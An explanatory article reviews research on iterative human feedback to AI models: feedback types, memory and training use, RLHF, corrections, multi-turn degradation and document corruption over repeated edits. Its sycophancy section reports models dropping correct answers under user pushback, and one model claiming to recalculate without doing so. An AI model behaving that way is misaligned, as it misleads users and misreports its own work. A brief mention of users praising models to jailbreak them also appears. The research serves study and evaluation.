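# Iterative human feedback on AI-generated content: what it achieves and where it fails

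## What is iterative feedback on generated content?

Iterative feedback on generated content means responding to a generative AI model's output in a way that shapes what it produces next. The model produces a draft, which may be text, code or an image. A reviewer, usually the user but sometimes a paid annotator, corrects the draft, edits it, rates it or asks for another, and the model generates a new version. Most longer chatbot conversations work this way. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sampled multi-turn conversations for its AI Fluency Index (2026) and found that people refined earlier answers in 85.7% of them. Some feedback affects only the current conversation, while some is stored in notes about the user or used to train the model.

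Suppose a charity officer asks a chatbot for a letter thanking donors to a winter appeal and gets 400 words. She deletes two paragraphs, pastes the shorter letter back into the chat and tells the chatbot that the appeal raised £48,000, not the £84,000 in the draft. The second draft has the right figure, but she dislikes it and presses the button for another without saying why. She copies the third draft into an email and sends it. She never presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the chatbot receives no signal that she sent the letter.

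### Kinds of feedback

The officer's message about the figure is a correction, which is a form of explicit feedback because she states her judgment outright. It is especially useful because it identifies the error and says how to fix it. Many corrections are vaguer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) distinguish three levels of detail: the user explains how to fix the problem, only points it out, or only says that the answer is wrong. For the letter, these would be "it was £48,000", "the total is wrong" and "this is wrong". If the user says only "this is wrong", the model has to guess whether the problem is the sum, the tone or the length.

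Deleting the paragraphs was a direct edit. The officer stated no judgment, so the edit is implicit feedback, which a system has to infer from behaviour. An edit provides a better version to compare with the draft line by line, but it doesn't explain the change. She may have found the paragraphs dull or needed the letter to fit on one page, and the right changes to the next letter depend on which it was. An edit also has to reach the system. If she had trimmed the letter in her word processor, the chatbot would not have received the change.

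When she rejects the second draft, a system can learn only that something was wrong with it. It may not even learn that, since people also press the button out of curiosity.

Users in chat give most of their feedback by sending another message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts such messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out. The paper labels 34 conversations picked at random from WildChat, a public log of chats with GPT models. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages from users and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward, and little of it was praise. The sample is small, and satisfied users have less reason to write a fifth message, so the figures describe long conversations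 rather than chatbot use in general.

Ratings are much rarer, because they don't help with the task in hand. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant over nine weeks and found a thumbs rating on 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones.

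Nam and colleagues also had a language model judge the tone of the developers' follow-up messages. It rated about 7% of all turns negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral. These figures are compatible with the finding that nearly every late message in WildChat was feedback, because feedback can be neutral in tone. For example, a request to label the y-axis of a plot, taken from Liu and colleagues, is neutral but still means that the plot was not good enough.

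Abandoning a session can also count as feedback. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector that searches the logs of AI agents for dissatisfied users and treats an abruptly abandoned session as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, equivalent to a thumbs-down. Signs inferred from wording have a weight of 0.8 or 0.5, which the detector multiplies by its confidence. It passes the session on for diagnosis if the highest product is at least 0.7. A rephrased question with weight 0.8 and 90% confidence scores 0.72, which is enough. Signs with weight 0.5 never reach the threshold, however many there are, because the detector does not add up the scores.

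When a user leaves without replying, that reveals almost nothing about whether they were satisfied. The officer, who got her letter, left as abruptly as someone who gave up. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended right after a poor attempt to fix the problem. Even users who keep typing reveal little about their satisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could detect dissatisfaction with an answer from the user's next message. It used 824 messages from ChatGPT conversations whose users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The score was roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best detector that read only the user's message reached 33%, and GPT-5.1,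 without special training, reached about 26%.

### Where feedback takes effect

Feedback can change the context of the current conversation, a memory that the system carries into later conversations, or the model's weights.

The context is the text that a model reads before it answers, including the earlier turns. When the officer writes that the appeal raised £48,000, her sentence joins the context and changes the next draft, but the model itself does not change. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve AI agents through feedback in words, sorts those methods by when the feedback acts and how long it lasts. A remark that step 3 of a calculation contains an error redirects the current task and leaves the model unchanged for future ones. The officer's correction likewise affects nobody else's letters, and unless the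 AI system has a memory, she would have to give the figure again in a new chat.

A memory is a note about a person or a task that a system stores and later puts back into the context. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, describes details that ChatGPT saves, on request or by itself, and information it draws from past chats. A note that the officer likes short letters could make her next appeal letter short from the start, but it could also shorten a grant report in which she wanted every detail. The note affects only the responses she gets, but it can last until someone changes or deletes it. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references without removing the source. Temporary chats create no memories.

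The weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Changing them requires further training, called fine-tuning, and the change affects everyone who uses the new version. The officer's conversation would be one of a great many, so its effect would be tiny, but it would extend to people with no connection to her charity.

Whether her conversation can be used for training depends on her account and settings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on chats from individual accounts unless the user opts out, and does not train on those from business accounts by default. Even if a user has opted out, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down allows the company to train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, under which the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five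 years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. A thumbs-up for the donor letter could therefore share the donors' names too, if the officer had pasted them in.

Many user reactions should not be trained into a model's weights. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. That is worth remembering for this user, but a model that learned it as a general lesson would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. They had a language model judge whether real negative feedback should apply to all future users with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% of the cases should. A human annotator who checked 165 of these judgments agreed with 86.1% of them. The officer's £48,000 figure would fail this test because it is true only of one appeal in one winter.

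### How feedback changes a model

The simplest way to train on human input is supervised fine-tuning. People supply requests together with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. Writing good answers is slow, and sometimes the people available can't do it. A preference pair, which is two outputs for the same request with one marked as better, is easier for people to provide. The officer's rejected draft and the one she sent would make such a pair, as would a draft and her edited version of it.

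Learning from people's judgments of behaviour is older than chatbots. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one after another, as an early forerunner. The main reference, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), reports experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts a score (the reward) for behaviour that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error towards a higher score, then improved the robot or the player. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. Without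 the reward model, people would have had to watch hundreds or thousands of hours of play.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives 1.5 to the letter the officer sent and 0.3 to the one she rejected, the difference is 1.2. σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the predicted chance that a reviewer would choose the sent letter is about 77%. Equal scores would give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would also give 77%. A reward therefore ranks a letter against other letters but doesn't measure its quality by itself.

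Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.26 if the reviewer picks the sent letter and 1.46 if she picks the other one, so unexpected choices change the scores most. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. That assumption lowers the example's 77% prediction to 74% and keeps every prediction at or below 95%.

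*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked between four and nine outputs per request, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs scored new outputs, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. A penalty limited how far the model drifted from its fine-tuned version, because training too hard against a learned score exploits the score's errors. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

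Lambert describes how RLHF has become one part of a longer process. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no human judgment where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, but no program can check in this way whether a thank-you letter strikes the right tone.

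### Three aims

A "better" draft can mean one that comes closer to what this person asked for, one that is correct, or one that is good for everyone it affects. If the officer had overlooked the £84,000, the letter she sent would have suited her perfectly but misinformed every donor. Nam and colleagues make the same point about their developers, who may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one they do not understand. A letter with the correct figure could still describe a family the charity helped in enough detail for the neighbours to recognise them. The officer could be pleased with it and the donors moved, but the family would have had no say in any of the drafts.

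Praise can even reward harmful behavior. In logs from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests behind positive feedback were attempts to jailbreak the model, or talk it out of its safety rules. The users praised the model to encourage it to comply.

Training on feedback from many people changes whose wishes count, but the three aims stay distinct. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT learned the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and judged answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to infer what each customer meant. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons, only one contractor gave a judgment. The customers' interests could also differ from their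 users' interests, for instance if a customer wanted a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they consider it impossible to train one system that fits everyone's preferences at once.

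## Does correcting a draft in conversation bring it closer to what the person wants?

In most experiments, correcting a draft in conversation brings it closer to what the person wants, provided that the correction is accurate and specifies what to change. Vague feedback helps less. However, models do worse when a user spreads a task's requirements over several messages, and many drop a correct answer when a user wrongly objects to it.

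### How a correction reaches the next draft

When the charity officer writes that the appeal raised £48,000, the chatbot does not open its letter and change one figure. Her message joins the request and the first letter in the context, from which the model generates a complete new letter, one word or part of a word at a time. In symbols, the second draft y₂ is a sample from

p(y₂ | x, y₁, f)

where x is the request, y₁ the first draft and f the feedback. If the officer had asked for another version without giving a reason, the model would have sampled from p(y₂ | x, y₁) instead. The value of the feedback is the difference in quality between drafts made with f and drafts made without it.

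The rejected draft stays in the context, so the model can reuse the wrong figure, even with the right one also there, or any phrase the officer disliked. Because it rewrites the whole letter, it can also change passages she was happy with.

### Repairing known errors

To measure what feedback adds, researchers need drafts whose faults they know. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a language model plant an error in each. They used four kinds of error:

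- Reversed cause and effect. High inflation forced the central bank to raise interest rates, but the altered answer claims that the higher rates forced up inflation.
- A missing detail. A command that should delete inactive users from a database loses its condition and deletes every user.
- A swapped name or number. The answer tells a programmer to load the wrong software library.
- Reversed logic. An installation that should go ahead only for administrators goes ahead only for everyone else.

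Planting each kind of error in each answer produced 2,000 faulty drafts. The language model also wrote feedback in the style of a hurried user, at the three levels of detail described earlier: how to fix the error, what is wrong, or only that something is wrong. A reviser model then produced two new versions of each draft, one with the feedback and one with only an instruction to improve the answer. Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the planted error was gone. The large reviser was Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They fixed the following shares of the errors:

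| Reviser | No feedback | "It's wrong" | What is wrong | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

The figures for the small model come from the paper's tables. The main text gives 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback, but the gain is more than 30 points in both. The large model gained only 9 points because it had little left to fix, but the share of errors that survived its revision fell by about two-thirds, from 13.7% to 4.4%.

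The large model removed most of the errors when asked only for a better answer, because a careful reader can detect a reversed inequality or a missing condition from the text. But nothing in the letter shows that the officer's £84,000 is wrong, so rereading would not have revealed the error, and her correction was worth far more than 9 points.

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong helped least, and in one case it may have done harm. Among errors that reversed cause and effect, the large model fixed 79.6% after this feedback and 84.8% without any feedback. The researchers tested the vaguer kinds of feedback on only about 100 questions per type of error, so the drop could be due to chance.

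These conditions favoured feedback because every complaint was true and the most detailed ones gave the solution. Gemini 3 Flash had also planted the errors and written the feedback, which may have made the errors easier for it to repair. The results cover only technical questions, because planting errors in creative writing worked poorly. Human annotators found that 92.2% of a sample of altered technical answers were wrong, compared with 59.4% of the creative ones. Changing a detail often does not spoil a story in the way that reversing a single comparison breaks a program.

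Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public chat logs. With the feedback, the large model resolved 89% of the complaints, up from 70% without it, and the small model resolved 53%, up from 26%. These figures are less certain because nobody knew the right answers. The checking model judged only whether a revision addressed the complaint. If a user wrote only "that is incorrect", a revision could address the complaint and still be incorrect.

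Human annotators repeated the check on a sample of cases. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. The real data therefore support the claim that feedback helps, but give little indication of how much. Even for the planted errors, the annotators could not rule out that a revision had introduced new mistakes elsewhere in a long answer.

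### Why an earlier study found feedback noisy

A year earlier, Liu and colleagues had reached a less encouraging result. They collected exchanges from LMSYS and WildChat in which a user had reacted negatively to an answer. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write two new answers, one from the original request alone and the other from the request, the failed answer and the user's complaint. A reward model scored both. On LMSYS, the answer written with the complaint scored higher in only 48% of comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint, and in 19% when it was not.

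The logs also contained the older chatbots' own replies to the complaints. Judged by the same reward model, these second answers were better than the first ones in 58% of cases on LMSYS and 74% on WildChat. So a user who corrected one of the weaker chatbots of 2023 had only slightly better than even odds of getting a better answer.

Liu and colleagues also tested the replacements as training data. They fine-tuned two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 replacements and compared the results on two benchmarks. One of these, MT-Bench, has 80 fairly short questions, each with a follow-up. In three of four comparisons on this test, models scored higher after training on replacements written with the complaint than on those written from scratch. Vicuna, for example, scored 6.86 after training on WildChat replacements that used the complaint and 6.38 with those that did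 not.

On WildBench, which consists of longer and more complicated requests from real users, models trained on replacements written using the complaint scored lower in all four comparisons than models trained on replacements written from scratch. Vicuna scored 26.0 before this training, 23.4 after training on replacements that used the complaint, and 28.0 after training on those written from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may become worse at following instructions that are already clear.

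Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automated judges missed the benefit of feedback. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs, to choose between revisions made with and without feedback. They showed it the question and the two revisions but not the feedback. On the real conversations, it chose the large model's revision made without feedback in 55% of cases and the one made with feedback in 33%, and rated the rest as ties. This matches the pattern Liu and colleagues had found.

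The researchers then kept only the cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other revision had not. A reliable judge would choose the fixed version every time. For planted errors, the judge chose it in 81% of the small model's cases but only 55% of the large model's. For real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%.

The judge could recognise the planted errors, choosing the original answer over the altered copy at least 96.6% of the time. Those two texts differed only in the error, whereas two revisions differ in many ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone, length and layout, and the judge seems to have given these too much weight.

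Judges also did worse on errors that a model could not find by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to repair unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to repair. An LLM judge is therefore less reliable on the errors where a person's feedback is most useful.

This casts doubt on the 48% and 19% that Liu and colleagues reported, since a reward model is also an automated judge and may share the weakness. The evidence from planted errors is fairly strong. The 34% for real complaints is weaker evidence because it relies on the check with a kappa of 0.24, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in that check.

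The training result still holds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training, but they did not train any models. GPT-4 assigned the WildBench scores, and a biased judge could have lowered them, but GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, where feedback helped.

The two papers also used different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared a corrected answer with one written from scratch by a model that never saw the failed draft. The later experiment compared revisions of the faulty draft made with and without feedback. It shows that revising with feedback is better, but does not test whether correcting a draft is better than starting again.

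### Ten attempts at one picture

People who generate images often start again with a better prompt. Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, gave 20 university students ten target pictures each, with ten attempts to recreate each one. After each attempt, the student compared the result with the target and edited the prompt. For half of the pictures, the student also saw a similarity score calculated by software. At the end, students ranked their ten attempts at each picture from most to least like the target.

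The study used four programs to score similarity, each with five students. Three agreed moderately well with the students' rankings. The fourth agreed poorly, so the researchers excluded it and the five students who used it, which left 150 sets of ten images. According to the remaining scores, the images became more similar to their targets over the first six attempts. From the seventh attempt on, the difference from the final score was too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing the score made no reliable difference to how well students did.

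The students' own rankings also favoured later attempts. If editing the prompts had made no difference, about 15 of the 150 favourites would have come from each round, but 44 came from the tenth and final round and 21 from the ninth. Students may have tended to prefer their last attempts, and the researchers acknowledge that fixing the number of rounds may have introduced a bias. Even so, 106 of the 150 favourites came from earlier rounds, so keeping only the final image would have meant losing the favourite about 70% of the time.

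### Requirements that arrive piece by piece

Each of the students' prompts described the picture completely. In a chat, the full description is often scattered across many messages, and models handle this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One instruction was a school maths problem about a boy, Jay, who is making snowballs. The user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and later adds that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will get three hours. The right answer is five, because eight melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

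All 15 models did worse when they received an instruction in pieces, one at a time, than when they received it all at once, losing an average of 39% of their original score. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries for 93% of the full instructions and 46% of the split ones. The researchers tested two models on instructions split into only two messages, and both still did worse. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the loss.

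Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a good run (the 90th percentile score) with a bad one (the 10th). Good runs scored 16% lower than they did with full instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to offer complete solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistaken attempts.

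Restating everything at the end of the conversation helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% with split instructions, 77% when the user finished by repeating all the requirements, and 91% when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The model had all the information in both of the last two cases, so the remaining 14-point gap is probably due to its earlier attempts being in the context. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation is going badly to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, and to take that summary into a new chat.

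Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026, and the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 13.7 points out of 100, followed by Grok 4.5 with 16.4. Qwen3-14B lost the most, 22.4 points.

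Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies were making its last answer worse. They took finished conversations, kept the user messages, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of 595 failed conversations now succeeded, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones now failed. Some of these changes are due to chance, because repeated runs do not always give the same result.

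The effect also depended on the task. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calling software tools but lowered them by 13 points on programming, perhaps because an unfinished program contains work worth keeping. Deleting all earlier drafts is therefore not a general solution. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that removing the earlier replies partly restored performance on split maths problems. In one of its examples, the model invented a detail in an early reply and carried it through several later ones, which led to a wrong final answer.

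Other researchers have tried to solve the problem by changing the user's messages or the model. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a second program rewrites what the user has said as one explicit instruction, which reduces the loss considerably. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to split instructions as they would to complete ones. The models reached 92 to 100% of their performance on complete instructions, so the weakness comes at least partly from training.

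In all these tests, the simulated user supplies missing requirements but never explains what is wrong with a draft. Real users do explain, which may help the model recover. But they also contradict themselves, leave things out and give up, so Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem.

It also matters whether a new request changes work already done. Models did no worse when the researchers gave them a document to translate two sentences at a time, because each new sentence left the earlier translation intact. By the same logic, the officer can safely ask for a postscript late in the conversation. But if she waits until then to mention that the letter is for companies rather than individual donors, almost every line has to change, and she would do better to start again with a full request.

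### When the correction is wrong

A model has to accept some corrections without being able to check them. If the officer had misread her accounts and the appeal had really raised £84,000, the chatbot would have replaced a true figure with a false one. Researchers study cases in which the model could have avoided such an error because it had already given the right answer. They use the term sycophancy for the tendency to agree with or please a user at the expense of accuracy.

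Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each test, the model answered a question, the user pushed back in one sentence, and the model answered again. A control version left out only the pushback, to measure how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

The effect of pushback on answers to 240 short moral questions varied by model. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild question had the larger effect, an increase of 22 points compared with 13 for the opposite view. Both kinds of pushback had little effect on Claude Opus 5.

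Pushback had much more effect on questions where a model's answers had varied before anyone objected. But some models also changed their answers when they had seemed certain. In all 21 trial answers, Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, but it called this wrong after a user expressed the opposite opinion.

Moral questions have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check whether a changed answer was an improvement. When users objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually worked through the problem again. It showed its calculations in 15% of replies when there was no objection and in 70 to 91% after most of the polite objections, and at least 84% of the recalculated answers were right. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones.

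Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view. In one exchange it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and replaced a correct result with a wrong one. A user would find both models responsive to correction and could tell them apart only by checking whether they showed their working. Nine of the eleven models ran with their reasoning mode off or at its minimum, so they may do better when allowed to reason for longer.

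Challenging every answer is a poor strategy with a model that easily changes its answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama and a Qwen model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 42% of cases under pushback, and from a wrong answer to the right one in about 13%. Suppose a user challenges 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The challenges would make about 34 right answers wrong and correct about three wrong ones. At these rates, challenging every answer improves the total only if fewer than about a quarter were right to begin with.

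*Not One Belief* (2026) found a similar imbalance on factual questions. Challenges that gave no reason or alternative answer led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did find that even "it's wrong" raised the rate of repair, but their drafts all contained an error that a model could often detect on a second look. A model that does not know a fact gains nothing from hearing that its guess was wrong. The drafts also gave the model no correct answers to abandon.

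Users who suggest a specific answer can mislead a model about as easily as they can help it. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer then accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%, so a patient who proposes a diagnosis to such a model learns little from its agreement.

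Training a model to stand firm does not necessarily solve this. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that efforts to stop a model from giving up right answers when the user offers no new information can also make it worse at correcting wrong answers when the user supplies evidence. A model that ignored every objection would keep all its right answers, but the officer could never get it to change the £84,000.

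## What gets damaged when a model revises the same work many times?

A single accurate correction usually improves a draft, but repeated revision can damage passages that nobody asked the model to change. Experiments have found altered facts in documents, changed meanings in essays and missing security checks in code. The best protection is to let the model change only the passage that needs changing.

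### Why passages nobody mentioned can change

Suppose the charity's letter invites donors to a lunch on 14 March, and the officer asks for a warmer opening. The chatbot rewrites the whole letter, so it may miscopy the date as 4 March. The officer may miss the error because she asked for a new opening and mainly reads that part.

The next revision starts from a letter with the wrong date. If she pastes that letter into a new chat, the model has no record of the original date. Errors therefore tend to remain until someone spots them, and each revision can add more.

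A model can also make the requested change but needlessly mention what it replaced. Fuller (2026), in *Accretive Editing*, describes replacing one AI service with another in a software project. When Claude updated the documentation, it wrote that the project worked with the new service "but no longer supports" the old one, which readers didn't need to know. The officer's letter might likewise tell donors that the appeal raised £48,000, not £84,000. Fuller recommends telling the model that the finished text should read as if it had been right from the start, though he has not completely stopped the problem.

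Code can accumulate clutter too. According to *SlopCodeBench* (2026), AI agents that repeatedly extend a program tend to add new logic to existing functions rather than divide it among smaller ones.

### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of damage with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of documents and editing tasks from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The main documents are real ones found online, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

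Checking edits in so many fields would normally require experts to write a correct answer for each one. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with another that undoes it. In one task, a model split the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merged those files back into one, in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original accounts. The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

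The score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version that comes back after k/2 round trips, and sim measures their similarity from 0 to 1. Each domain has its own similarity program. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kg does not.

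The researchers tested 19 models. These are some of the average scores, as percentages:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25% over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart at the end, so a short test would have been misleading. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones probably lose less, since the score rose by 57 points in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

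Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models still scoring at least 98% after 20 edits. The researchers consider a model ready to work unsupervised at that level, which Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly corrupted it. To separate the two, the researchers counted items such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after the revisions. If a recipe starts with ten ingredients, comes back with nine and scores 0.7 out of 1, the missing ingredient accounts for 0.1 of the loss and errors in what remains account for 0.2. By this method, deletion explained 70 to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for the two Claude models. A second analysis labelled individual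 failures and found a smaller contrast between models, with deletion making up 28 to 43% of failures. Corruption is harder for a reviewer to notice than deletion, because a wrong amount doesn't make a ledger any shorter.

Longer documents suffered more damage. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 91% after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60% when the documents were about 10,000 tokens long. Irrelevant files also lowered scores. The main experiment included some to imitate a real workplace, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

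### What the test leaves out

No one reviewed the intermediate documents, so the 25% is the damage reviewers would have had to catch. It does not show how much they would have missed. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a reply to the discussion that followed, calls the benchmark a stress test and notes that commercial systems can add checks the experiment lacked.

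A model could in principle get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. An LLM judge examined about 12,400 edits and found that the models attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of cases, but only part of it in about one in six. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The main dispute is about the tools the models were given. In the main experiment, models had to write out every modified file in full. When four GPT models also had tools for reading files, writing files and running code, their final scores averaged 6 points lower than without tools. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the developer Simon Willison objected that reading a whole file and writing it back is the same risky process with an extra step. The experiment did not provide the command coding assistants usually have for replacing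 one piece of text without changing the rest of the file.

The models could have written code to make such replacements, and GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits. Still, Laban and colleagues describe their set-up as basic. Their result shows that giving a model some tools isn't enough to prevent damage, but it is weak evidence about assistants with well-designed editing commands.

The study also included a small test on images, in which no model kept more than 30% similarity to the original after 20 edits. This result probably exaggerates the damage. One task was to repaint a photograph in the style of Van Gogh and then restore it, but when restoring it the model saw only the painted version, which no longer contained all the detail of the photograph.

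### How small losses add up

If each revision preserves a share p of the content, the share left after n revisions is pⁿ. With p = 98.5%, 93% remains after five revisions, 86% after ten and 74% after 20. Any two successive drafts would look almost identical to a reviewer, even though a quarter of the content would be gone by the 20th revision. These figures are close to the actual results of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

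The formula assumes a constant rate of loss, but the actual losses slowed. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% in its first round trip. Ten round trips at that rate would have left 56%, but it kept 71.5%. Repetition is one likely reason, because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits and the later rounds reused earlier ones. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single pair ten times, it kept 87%, compared with 67% for varied edits to the same documents. Losses still continued, and after 100 edits GPT-5.4 had kept less than 60%.

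The damage was also uneven. Most round trips did little harm, but a few lowered the score by 10 points or more, and these large drops made up 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss. About 45% of its runs had no large drops. The average therefore describes few documents well, because many were only slightly damaged and others lost far more than a quarter.

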